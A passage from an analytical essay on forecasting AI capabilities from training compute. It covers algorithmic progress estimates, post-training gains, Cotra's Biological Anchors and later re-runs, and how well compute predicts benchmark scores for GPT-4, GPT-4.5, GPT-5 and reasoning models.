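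When GPT-4 came out, Branwen again compared it with 2020 expectations, writing that it looked like "what you might've predicted in May 2020 as the immediate obvious followup". He made the comparison in a comment on Robert_AIZI's *GPT-4* (2023), a summary posted the day after the model's release.

He meant this as a complaint. Researchers he respected had settled GPT-3's design about three years earlier, and he had expected more from them since then than a larger version of the same idea. He suspected that OpenAI was hiding a major advance or had lost time on a design that failed. His comment is weak evidence that GPT-4 was predictable, since he wrote it after the release and was judging the general kind of model, not its scores. He also described GPT-4 as a much bigger DALL-E 1 that handled mostly text. DALL-E 1, OpenAI's first model for generating images from descriptions, came out in January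 2021, so even his idea of the obvious successor drew on something that nobody outside OpenAI had seen in May 2020.

The release date surprised people who shared his view of the trend. Another commenter under the same post had expected GPT-4 in 2021, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had each followed its predecessor by about a year. Branwen attributed the delay to OpenAI being busy turning GPT-3 into a product, and to no competitor having released anything clearly better. He guessed that training had not begun until around February 2022. An outsider could not have worked out the start date from the scaling laws or GPT-3's scores, but a forecaster with dated compute figures would not have had to guess.

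## What did a forecaster need to know besides compute?

A FLOP used for training in 2022 almost certainly improved a model more than one used in 2019, but the curves in the earlier sections treat them as equal. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, researchers improved network designs, training settings and training text. By the central published estimate, these changes let a model reach the same loss with about 70 times less compute. Developers also found ways to raise a model's scores after its main training run with little extra compute. A forecaster who knew only the physical compute would have missed both kinds of gain. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, the best-known compute-based forecast of 2020, allowed for such gains but underestimated them.

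### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured it for image recognition, using AlexNet's 2012 result as the fixed level. Their version of AlexNet had the right label among its top five predictions for 79.1% of test images. They trained later networks and counted the FLOP each had used when it first matched that score. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, and EfficientNet, published in 2019, needed 44 times less, which is a halving about every 16 months over seven years. Moore's law would have cut the cost of compute only 11-fold over the same period.

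Small choices in training change the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet had 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its developers had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the learning rate schedule often changed a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

The method also leaves out the progress made in reaching a level of performance for the first time, because AlexNet can't be compared with older systems that never matched it. Hernandez and Brown suggest that DQN, an earlier game-playing method, could easily have needed a thousand times AlphaGo's compute to play Go as well. They therefore think the 44-fold figure may greatly underestimate progress in image recognition. The same problem affects any estimate for GPT-4, because no earlier model had reached its scores.

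"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" defined effective compute as physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Between 2012 and 2018, physical compute for the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and the best image network of 2018 was 25 times as efficient as AlexNet, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. Someone using only 2012 methods would have had to scale up physical compute by that much.

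Their paper also reports that the 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute, equivalent to halving the compute needed every six months.

### The estimate for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* takes a statistical approach, because few researchers have retrained old language models to a common standard. It collects published results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, on three standard test texts, and fits a version of the Chinchilla formula to them:

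L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The new variable, t, is the publication date in years. If *b* is positive, a token in a later year has the same effect on loss as several tokens in an earlier one, and if *a* is positive, the same holds for parameters. Since compute is about 6ND, the two gains multiply. If better methods doubled both the value of a parameter and the value of a token every 16 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every eight months.

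*Algorithmic progress in language models* compares about 90 versions of this model and finds that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss has halved about every eight months, with an interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Its preferred version gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4 in effective compute

The study dates models by publication, and 49 months passed between GPT-2's announcement and GPT-4's release. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every H months, efficiency improves by a factor of 2^(49/H) over that period. Multiplying this factor by the 5,000- to 10,000-fold growth in physical compute gives the growth in effective compute.

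| Compute needed halves every | Where the figure comes from | Gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 months | slow end of the interval | 5 times | 23,000 to 47,000 times |
| 16 months | image recognition | 8 times | 42,000 to 84,000 times |
| 8 months | central estimate for language | 70 times | 350,000 to 700,000 times |
| 6.1 months | preferred version of the model | 260 times | 1.3 to 2.6 million times |
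| 2 months | fast end of the interval | 24 million times | over 100 billion times |

The last row is absurd, and the study's researchers are sceptical of such fast rates. On the central estimate, algorithms account for about a third of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Someone using GPT-2's methods would have needed about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match GPT-4's loss. The algorithmic gain is 38-fold instead of 70-fold if counted only to August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

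A forecaster who ignored algorithmic progress would have expected GPT-4's loss to require 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP of physical compute. With compute growing four- to fivefold a year, that forecast would have been almost three years late. Information available at the time would have removed much of that delay. A 2013 survey by Katja Grace found that algorithmic gains in fields such as chess and Go were 50–100% as large as the gains from hardware. In May 2020, Hernandez and Brown published their estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months. Someone who applied it would have expected an eightfold gain rather than a 70-fold one, and been about a year late.

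Correcting for algorithmic progress improves a forecast only if the forecaster has also chosen the right curve from compute to score. In the HellaSwag illustration, a power law fitted to the four smallest GPT-3 models reached GPT-4's score at 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the central rate, algorithmic progress over the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 gives a 19-fold gain. That lowers the requirement to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and makes the forecast less than a year late instead of nearly three. The sigmoid fitted to the same four models was already more than a year early, and the same correction makes it at least three years early. GPT-4 also landed on Finnveden's trend, which makes little allowance for these gains.

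In 2022 DeepMind found a better balance between parameters and training text, an algorithmic improvement equivalent to two to four times the compute. A forecaster who uses the resulting Chinchilla formula for GPT-4 and then multiplies by 70 for algorithmic progress counts that improvement twice.

### How far to trust the rate

Most of the gain is extrapolated. Extending the rate from 2014 to 2023 implies that modern methods need 1/22,000 as much compute for the same performance, but the largest gain between any two models in the study's data is less than half that. Some improvements also work only at certain scales. A particular tokenizer may help a small model but not a large one, and the transformer does worse than older designs at small scale but better at large scale.

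The average rate of progress since 2012 includes the gain from the transformer, which GPT-2 already used. The study estimates that the transformer was worth about ten times the compute, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. That alone would suggest slower progress after GPT-2, but when the researchers split the data at different years, they found slightly faster progress in the later part. They say the test is too weak to settle the question.

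Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more basic objection. The formula assumes that everyone who publishes in the same year has equally good methods. In fact some developers are ahead, and the data do not record by how much. This matters if a developer's methods influence how much compute it uses, which can happen in two ways:

- Developers with better methods may also train on more text. The fit then credits their low losses to the text, and underestimates algorithmic progress.
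- Developers with better methods may train on less text, because they can beat their rivals without more. The fit then finds that text hardly matters, attributes the improvement to the passing of time, and overestimates algorithmic progress.

Whitfill used the study's real dates and amounts of text to simulate a positive and a negative correlation between methods and text. With a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%. The size of these errors depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

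For evidence on the direction, he compares estimates of β, the exponent for text. Experiments that hold methods fixed give about 0.37, while the observational study gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is a fitted number divided by β, so a β nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. He calls this "very much a first-pass argument".

I think ninefold is far too much. It would mean a halving every six years and a gain of only 1.6 times between GPT-2 and GPT-4, less than the gain from better balancing parameters and text alone. The gap between the exponents also has a more harmless explanation. The experiments measured how fast the reducible loss falls. The study left the irreducible loss out of its formula, so its exponent describes the total loss, which falls slowly because most of it is irreducible. This omission shrinks the estimated effects of compute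 and time in the same proportion, so their ratio can still be right. The study's researchers report that including the irreducible loss did not change their halving times. Whitfill is still right that the bias could run either way, and only experiments that vary methods and compute separately could measure it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, try to separate the two by a different route. They place 179 models on one scale of ability, using scores on 38 benchmarks, and assume that

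ability = k × log(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods. They estimate k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in one family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. Then they see how fast b rises among the best models.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50, compared with about threefold in the study of loss. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about k. Two of the model families imply a four- or fivefold fall a year. The third, LLaMA 3.1, implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues do not know why it differs. If they compare the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores, the central estimate rises to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

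The sixfold rate can't fairly be extended back to 2019, which would give a gain of about 1,500 times between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The estimate takes k from models Meta released in 2023 and 2024 and uses test scores, which also rise when developers improve a model after its main training run. The estimates based on loss leave those improvements out.

### Gains after the main training run

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express these later improvements in units of compute. The calculation has four steps:

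1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score.
2. Add the improvement, such as a better prompt, and measure the new score.
3. Find the compute C′ that an unimproved model would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

The 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, shown one solved example, scored higher on SuperGLUE than the 175-billion-parameter version shown none. Both trained on the same amount of text, so the larger version used 26 times the compute, and adding one example improved the smaller version's score more than that increase in compute did. The table gives some of their other results.

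| Improvement | Where it helped | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | CoQA and a test of physical common sense | about 2 |
| Prompting the model to write out its reasoning | GSM-8K | about 9 |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific and mathematical text | science tests | about 5 |
| The same | mathematics tests | more than 67 |
| The same, plus taking the most common of many answers | two mathematics tests | more than 2,000 |
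| Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences | following instructions | more than 3,900 |
| The same | many standard language tests | none |
| A program that searches through many attempts | HumanEval | more than 10 |

The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training run. Some of the methods make the model much more expensive to use. The search program on HumanEval makes it about 80 times more expensive, and with that program GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 used in the ordinary way.

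Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They worked from published scores and have little confidence in any single figure. Many of the gains are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues could only observe that an improved small model had beaten a larger one. Their definition of a gain also requires both models to have a good balance of parameters and training text, which the largest GPT-3 model did not. By the Chinchilla formula, a well-balanced model could have matched that model's loss with about 40% of its compute, which would reduce the gain on SuperGLUE from 26 to about 10. For written-out reasoning, they found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

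A gain on one test is weak evidence of a gain on another, so a forecaster can't multiply these numbers into effective compute as one can with algorithmic progress. The forecaster has to know which improvements apply to which score. Few of them apply to MMLU, in line with OpenAI's finding that post-training made no difference on average on multiple-choice exams. For GSM-8K, a ninefold gain corresponds to 16 to 19 months of growth in physical compute, and a forecaster who did not foresee written-out reasoning would have predicted the score about that much too late.

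A forecaster with 2019 information could not have predicted any of this in detail. They might have guessed that developers would find improvements that needed little extra compute, since developers usually do, but could not have estimated how much those improvements would help.

### Biological Anchors

Cotra's report applied the idea of effective compute to a much larger question, the date of human-level AI. Earlier writers had estimated that date from the speed of the human brain. By the account in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 revised this to 2040. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to *train* such a system. Her model works as follows:

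1. Estimate how many FLOP the training run would need with the methods of 2020. Cotra made several guesses, called anchors, and gave each a weight.
2. Reduce that requirement every year to allow for algorithmic progress.
3. Estimate the compute of the largest affordable run in each year, from the price of computation and developers' willingness to spend.
4. Find the year in which the affordable compute passes the requirement. Because the anchors give a range of requirements, the result is a probability for each year.

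Most of the anchors start from the computing power of the human brain. Three of these differ in the length of activity the system must learn to handle, from seconds to years. The largest anchor is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history. GPT-3 had used about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra's median date was around 2050.

Scott Alexander reviewed the report when it was new and returned to it in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks the report was right that progress would come from compute and that effective compute would be a good measure of it, but that its forecast date was about twenty years too late. He attributes most of the error to the report's growth rates. The table gives his figures, taken from a 2025 review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data. The 2.8 is not in the essay but follows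 from the other two numbers in its column.

| Growth per year | Expected by Cotra and by Davidson | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The number 3.6 appears twice, as the expected growth in effective compute and as the actual growth in physical compute. This may be a coincidence or a mistake. Crox's own comparison for the Davidson model shows a wider gap, with expected growth of about 2.5 times and actual growth of 12 times. In either version, most of the shortfall comes from algorithmic progress, which accounts for about three quarters of it in the table, measured in orders of magnitude.

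A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP is twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Effective compute would reach it in about 22 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in under 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold a year. If Cotra had known the true growth in physical compute, like the forecaster in the thought experiment, but had kept her estimate for algorithms, she would have projected growth of 4.7-fold a year and a wait of 18 years. Knowing the growth in physical compute would therefore have corrected less than half of the error in the date.

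### Where the 30% came from

In the passage that Alexander quotes, Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She started from Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every 16 months, and from a colleague's reading of Grace's survey, which suggested 13 to 36 months. She then deliberately assumed slower progress, because researchers can work directly on a benchmark such as ImageNet but not on reducing the compute needed for a human-level system that does not exist yet. The 30% annual improvement that Alexander reports corresponds to a halving every 32 months, twice Hernandez and Brown's figure.

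A halving every 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year, so even the unadjusted figure would have been far below the 200% that Alexander gives as the true rate. About two thirds of the shortfall came from the number she borrowed and a third from her adjustment. Hernandez and Brown's figure for translation, a halving every six months, would have been much closer for language models, though slightly too fast.

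Alexander explains the error by the choice of task. He argues that matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet made the obvious improvements. The evidence for this is mixed. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the halving time for image recognition is 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 5.4 months at 84%, and 0.7 months at 88%. Most of the difference comes from the last threshold, and Erdil and Besiroglu present this variation as a reason to distrust measurements that depend on one threshold. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target on ImageNet and found almost the same halving time, 17 months instead of 16.

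The choice of method probably mattered as much. When Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to image recognition, they got a halving time of about nine months, close to the figure for language. Their work came out in 2022, so a forecaster in 2020 could not have known this, but the rates in Hernandez and Brown's paper already varied enough to justify a wide forecast. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for this, because it used single fixed values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency instead of ranges that reflected how little anyone knew.

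### Correct inputs in an old model

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model. It keeps the idea that some amount of effective compute is enough for human-level AI, and adds the effect of AI systems that can do part of the work of AI research before AI reaches that level. The important new quantity is the ratio of the compute needed to train a system that can do every cognitive task to the compute needed for one that can do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. Davidson's best guess was 10,000. The model's median date was 2043, compared with the 2053 that Alexander gives for Cotra's.

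Crox re-ran Davidson's model in 2025 and got a date of about 2030. Alexander presents this as the result of putting Epoch AI's growth rates into the old model. If the new growth rates alone produced that date, it would be a striking success for compute-based forecasting, because the model's structure would have been sound and only its inputs wrong.

Crox changed the growth rates and cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He got the lower figure by judging that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and working upwards from there. His calculation started from the model's date of 2040 for automating the whole economy.

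| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

His overall estimate of 2030 averages scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035, some of which assume that growth slows. The corrected growth rates alone bring the date forward by about six years. The rest comes from a new judgement about how close existing systems already were, which nobody could have made in 2020 or 2023. The same kind of hindsight affects retrodictions of GPT-4. Crox concedes that the 2.5% is hard to ground in evidence.

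### What the re-run can and cannot test

Nobody can check the new date yet. Alexander notes that 2030 matches what many people in the field now expect, but those expectations are also forecasts, and some rest on the same growth rates, so the agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Cotra and Davidson also did not fit their models to past milestones. A scaling law for HellaSwag predicts a score at every level of compute, so anyone can check it against GPT-3 and then GPT-4. The main forecast in Biological Anchors concerns a single threshold that no system has reached. It doesn't predict exam scores, so GPT-4's results can't test it. One could test the method on an ability that machines already have. For example, one could estimate the computation in the part of the brain that recognises objects, derive a training requirement from it, and compare that with the compute at which networks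 first matched people. If the method had put the requirement several orders of magnitude too high for vision, there would be little reason to trust it for everything else.

The anchors themselves have had only one rough check so far. The lowest of the three anchors that depend on task length assumes that a system only needs to learn tasks that last seconds. Measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete, show that models can complete longer tasks without being human-level in general. Alexander thinks this rules out the anchor, and that a horizon of years is too demanding.

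He does not think the remaining uncertainty matters much, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and the dates barely change if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working over hours to days. I agree with critics who find this unconvincing. Averaging removes errors when several methods estimate the same quantity and miss in different directions by chance. The evolution anchor is nearly all a count of the computation done by nematode worms over hundreds of millions of years, which is not a noisy measurement of how much a developer must use. If it cancels against an equally poor guess at the other end, that is luck, and the model's answer then depends on one anchor, chosen because it seems reasonable.

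The size of the requirement also affects the date more than Alexander allows. Each order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by almost two years at 3.6-fold annual growth, and by about one year at 10.7-fold. Crox reduced the requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude, which moved the date by eight years in his calculation, more than the corrected growth rates did.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the approach was unsound, partly because he did not trust the anchors and partly because he expected a new kind of method to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such method had arrived by early 2026 and progress still followed measurable trends. Critics point to the reasoning models that appeared from 2024, which gain much of their ability by computing for longer when they answer a question. Whether or not these models are a new paradigm, they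 use compute that a forecast based on the main training run leaves out.

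## Does training compute still predict scores for models built after GPT-4?

Training compute still roughly predicts the scores of models built after GPT-4, more accurately on tests of knowledge than on mathematics. It no longer reliably predicts which new model will be best. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 clearly outscored GPT-4.5, although it was probably trained with less compute.

### One line through many developers' models

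Scaling laws come from models that one team trains with one set of methods. To predict the next model from any company, a forecaster needs a relation that holds across different methods. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) fits such a relation to Epoch AI's data on two tests. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

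Below about 10²⁴ FLOP, most models did little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, and some did worse because they misinterpreted the question format. Above that, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 points. On MATH Level 5 it added about 17 points, with much more scatter. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, GPQA scores rise 7 or 8 points a year, so a forecast that misses by 8 points is about a year early or late.

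Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 scored higher than older ones with the same compute, which makes the slopes hard to interpret. The slopes are too steep if developers trained their larger models later, because they then include some of the gain from better methods, and too flat if the newest models in the data are small and unusually good. Denain also had to leave out many of the top models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody had a compute estimate for them.

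### Measuring a model by its other scores

Raw compute is a poor common scale because developers differ in how efficiently they use it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* replaces it with a measure of ability derived from other benchmarks. The study covers 77 models without instruction tuning, from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. The method has four steps:

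1. Collect each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM-8K and HumanEval.
2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that best summarise the differences between models. Three combinations capture about 97% of the variation. One of them, roughly an average of all eight scores, captures nearly 80% alone. The other two emphasise reasoning and programming.
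3. Choose a new task and fit a sigmoid that predicts its score from the three combinations, using only the weaker models.
4. Apply the fitted curve to the stronger models.

Within a family, the main combination rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which explains over 90% of its variation. So for any one family, the score on the new task is a sigmoid in log compute, the curve Finnveden used for GPT-3. But the position and steepness of the curve differ between families, so a single curve fitted to all of them averages over these differences.

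The researchers fitted the method to models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the compute used for the smallest Llama 2, and tested it on larger ones. They chose four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Models that did only slightly better than chance were often enough to predict where scores would start rising sharply. Predictions from raw compute were much worse. On the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to lower the limit to a quarter of its original value because many models below it already had nearly perfect scores, which would have made the test too easy.

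They also predicted GPT-4's results on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model must act over many steps. They held out the best tenth of the models on each and predicted their scores accurately from models more than 10 points weaker. HumanEval scores had a large weight in both predictions, so programming ability seems to matter on these tasks. In September 2024 the researchers checked the predictions they had registered that May against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and again found them accurate.

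The method needs the new model's scores on other tests, so it can fill in missing scores for GPT-4 but can't predict its scores before training. To do that, a forecaster would also need to know how ability rises with compute in OpenAI's own family of models. Estimating this requires smaller models trained in the same way, which only OpenAI had.

### The best score at each level of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) handle differences in method another way in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They predict the score that a developer with good methods could reach with a given amount of compute, rather than the average model's score.

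They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and tested about 2,400 more themselves, with releases up to March 2026. Most are fine-tuned versions of far fewer base models. They assign each version the compute of its base model, so the 197 versions of Llama 3 8B from early 2025 all have the same compute but many different scores.

For each benchmark they fitted a sigmoid,

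score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b × log C))

where C is the base model's training compute, y₀ is the lowest score, L is the height of the rise, and b cannot be negative, so the curve never falls. They placed the curve at the 98th percentile, meaning that 98% of the models at each level of compute should score at or below it. The fitting procedure does this by counting a point above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below.

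Using the highest score would have been simpler but unreliable, because it rises with the number of models submitted and a single outlier can set it. One version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, a collection of hard BIG-bench tasks, while the next best version scored 36%. The higher-scoring version might have been overfitted to the benchmark or trained on leaked test questions, but Zhang and colleagues did not investigate.

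The table gives the curve's value at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, and how the curve behaved over time.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 82.8% | some early rise |
| BBH | varied hard tasks | 70.0% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge, harder than MMLU | 56.3% | stable |
| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | 53.9% | rising |
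| MuSR | reasoning in several steps | 53.5% | stable |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4% | stable |

The GPQA figure is well above chance, while Denain found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP scored close to chance. The results are compatible because the GPQA figure describes the best models, while Denain's finding is about typical ones. GPQA Diamond is also only a subset of the full question set.

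#### Fitting on one period and testing on the next

To test whether the curves hold for later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into the period up to June 2024 and the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted each curve on one period and measured the share of models from the next period that scored at or below it. The coverage error is the difference between that share and 98%. It stayed within two percentage points in all three tests on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many of the new models beat the old curve in the earliest test.

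The error of two percentage points comes from a lenient measure. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so a curve that is too high has an error of at most two points, and a flat line at a score of 100% would pass on every benchmark. Because the test can only catch curves that are too low, Zhang and colleagues also report the loss they used for fitting, which penalises curves that are too high. Averaged over all six benchmarks and three tests, that loss was 21% lower for the sigmoid than for a flat line that ignored compute. The average coverage error was 2.2% for the sigmoid and 3.6% for the flat line. Compute therefore improves the predictions, but by less than the two-point error suggests.

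Each test also covers only the next quarter. A longer-range check used models that Zhang and colleagues had tested themselves, some from a year after the leaderboard closed. The old curves still lay above nearly all the new scores, and the exceptions were mainly on MATH Level 5. This check is also one-sided, because a curve that was much too high would pass.

#### Why this is not a test of extrapolation

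Zhang and colleagues left out of their tests any model whose compute lay outside the range that the two periods share, to avoid extrapolating beyond the compute they had observed. So a curve fitted in one quarter was never tested on a model trained with more compute than those it was fitted on.

Retrodicting GPT-4 requires extending the curve upward, but data from smaller models constrain the top of a sigmoid least. The leaderboard could not have provided a strong test, because the largest base models with at least ten versions on it had only about 70 billion parameters. The curve's largest errors were also concentrated in a few groups of models with medium to high compute, which suggests that extending it upward may be unreliable.

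The result therefore supports the narrower claim that, on knowledge tests, the best score attainable with a given amount of compute changed slowly enough between 2024 and 2025 that a forecaster could have reused the previous quarter's curve for models of familiar sizes.

#### Why the mathematics curve moves

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raise mathematics scores much more than knowledge scores. Base models already score close to the best attainable level for their compute on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. A base model also often scores lower than another trained with less compute. After post-training, the best scores rise with compute much more consistently.

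Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best score that a model with 13 billion parameters could reach at the start and the end of their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a large gain for a benchmark whose curve is supposed to be stable. A likely explanation is that developers now train models of that size on far more text, which takes more compute. But small changes from one quarter to the next can also add up over several years, and the quarterly tests would hardly show them.

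In a separate set of frontier results that includes closed models, GPQA Diamond scores again rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and on a mock version of the AIME, a school mathematics contest, did not. Denain had found a noisy gain of 17 points on MATH Level 5. The difference is probably due to which models each analysis included, so a mathematics score can be a poor guide to a model's training compute.

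### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a straightforward test of more compute. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said the project was "aiming for another 10x jump" and explained that no single cluster was large enough for the run. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow compared the result with a trend fitted to eight text models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Meta had little time to improve its methods between them, so most of the differences in their performance should come from compute. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 for pre-training, the main training run in which a model learns to predict text, it did as well as the trend predicted or better.

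The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a way to check this against other models. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues to put models on one scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scores below come from Epoch AI. The compute figures for the two Chinese models come from a contributor to *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a LessWrong forum discussion.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Index |
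|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 10 times GPT-4's | 137.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 142.0 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 140.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5's | 150.0 |

GPT-4.5 probably used the most compute of the five, yet only GPT-4 scored lower. It used about 70 times as much compute as the Chinese models under the tenfold assumption, or 100 to 200 times as much by the LessWrong contributor's estimate. Some of that gap arises because the Chinese models activate only a small part of their parameters for each token, which the contributor thinks makes their compute about twice as effective. The score ranges of Kimi K2 and GPT-4.5 overlap, so their order is uncertain, but DeepSeek-R1's range is entirely above GPT-4.5's.

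The average slope that Ho and colleagues found for three Llama families implies that ten times the compute should add about 9 Index points (7 to 11 across the families). GPT-4.5 gained 11.4 points over GPT-4, which puts it at the top of that range, as tmychow also found with a different method. The gain is still disappointing because nearly two years separated the models. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 units a year on their scale, or 7 Index points, which would have added another 14 points over that time. Their rate includes the gains from the reasoning models of late 2024, so it probably overstates what a model of GPT-4.5's type could have gained.

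GPT-5 was the real break from the earlier pattern of scaling up pre-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each earlier GPT release had been about a hundred times larger than the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. It instead used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5 and gained over 12 Index points in five months.

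Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers divided compute between pre-training and post-training. Until 2024, they typically used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then they found techniques that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. For example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training.

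OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 or a larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training material, and was under pressure from rivals. Epoch analyst Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been "a big disaster" for OpenAI.

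Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, which would be more than fiftyfold over the same period, but the models that used the most compute were not always the best. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute and did not clearly beat its rivals.

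The scaling trend for pre-training therefore held for GPT-4.5, as far as anyone can tell, but the model trained with the most compute was no longer the best. A forecaster in 2019 could have chosen the right model to predict by knowing which language-model run would be the largest of 2022, but by 2025 choosing the largest run would have meant predicting the wrong model.

### Compute spent on answering

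The new post-training techniques produced the reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the compute this takes doesn't count as training compute.

DeepSeek's models give an unusually clean comparison because the company built DeepSeek-R1 by giving its existing model V3 further training in reasoning. V3 has 133.1 points on the Index, and the original R1, released less than a month later, has 139.7. At 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute, the 6.6-point gain is roughly equivalent to a fivefold increase, though each score is uncertain by several points. A forecast based on pre-training compute would have given the two models the same score.

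Many reasoning models also have settings for how long they think, so one model with one training compute figure can have several scores. Epoch AI explains that the Index uses the highest score on each benchmark in such cases. This is a sensible way to measure the limit of what a model can do, but a plot of the Index against training compute then includes the gains from extra thinking but not the compute used for it.

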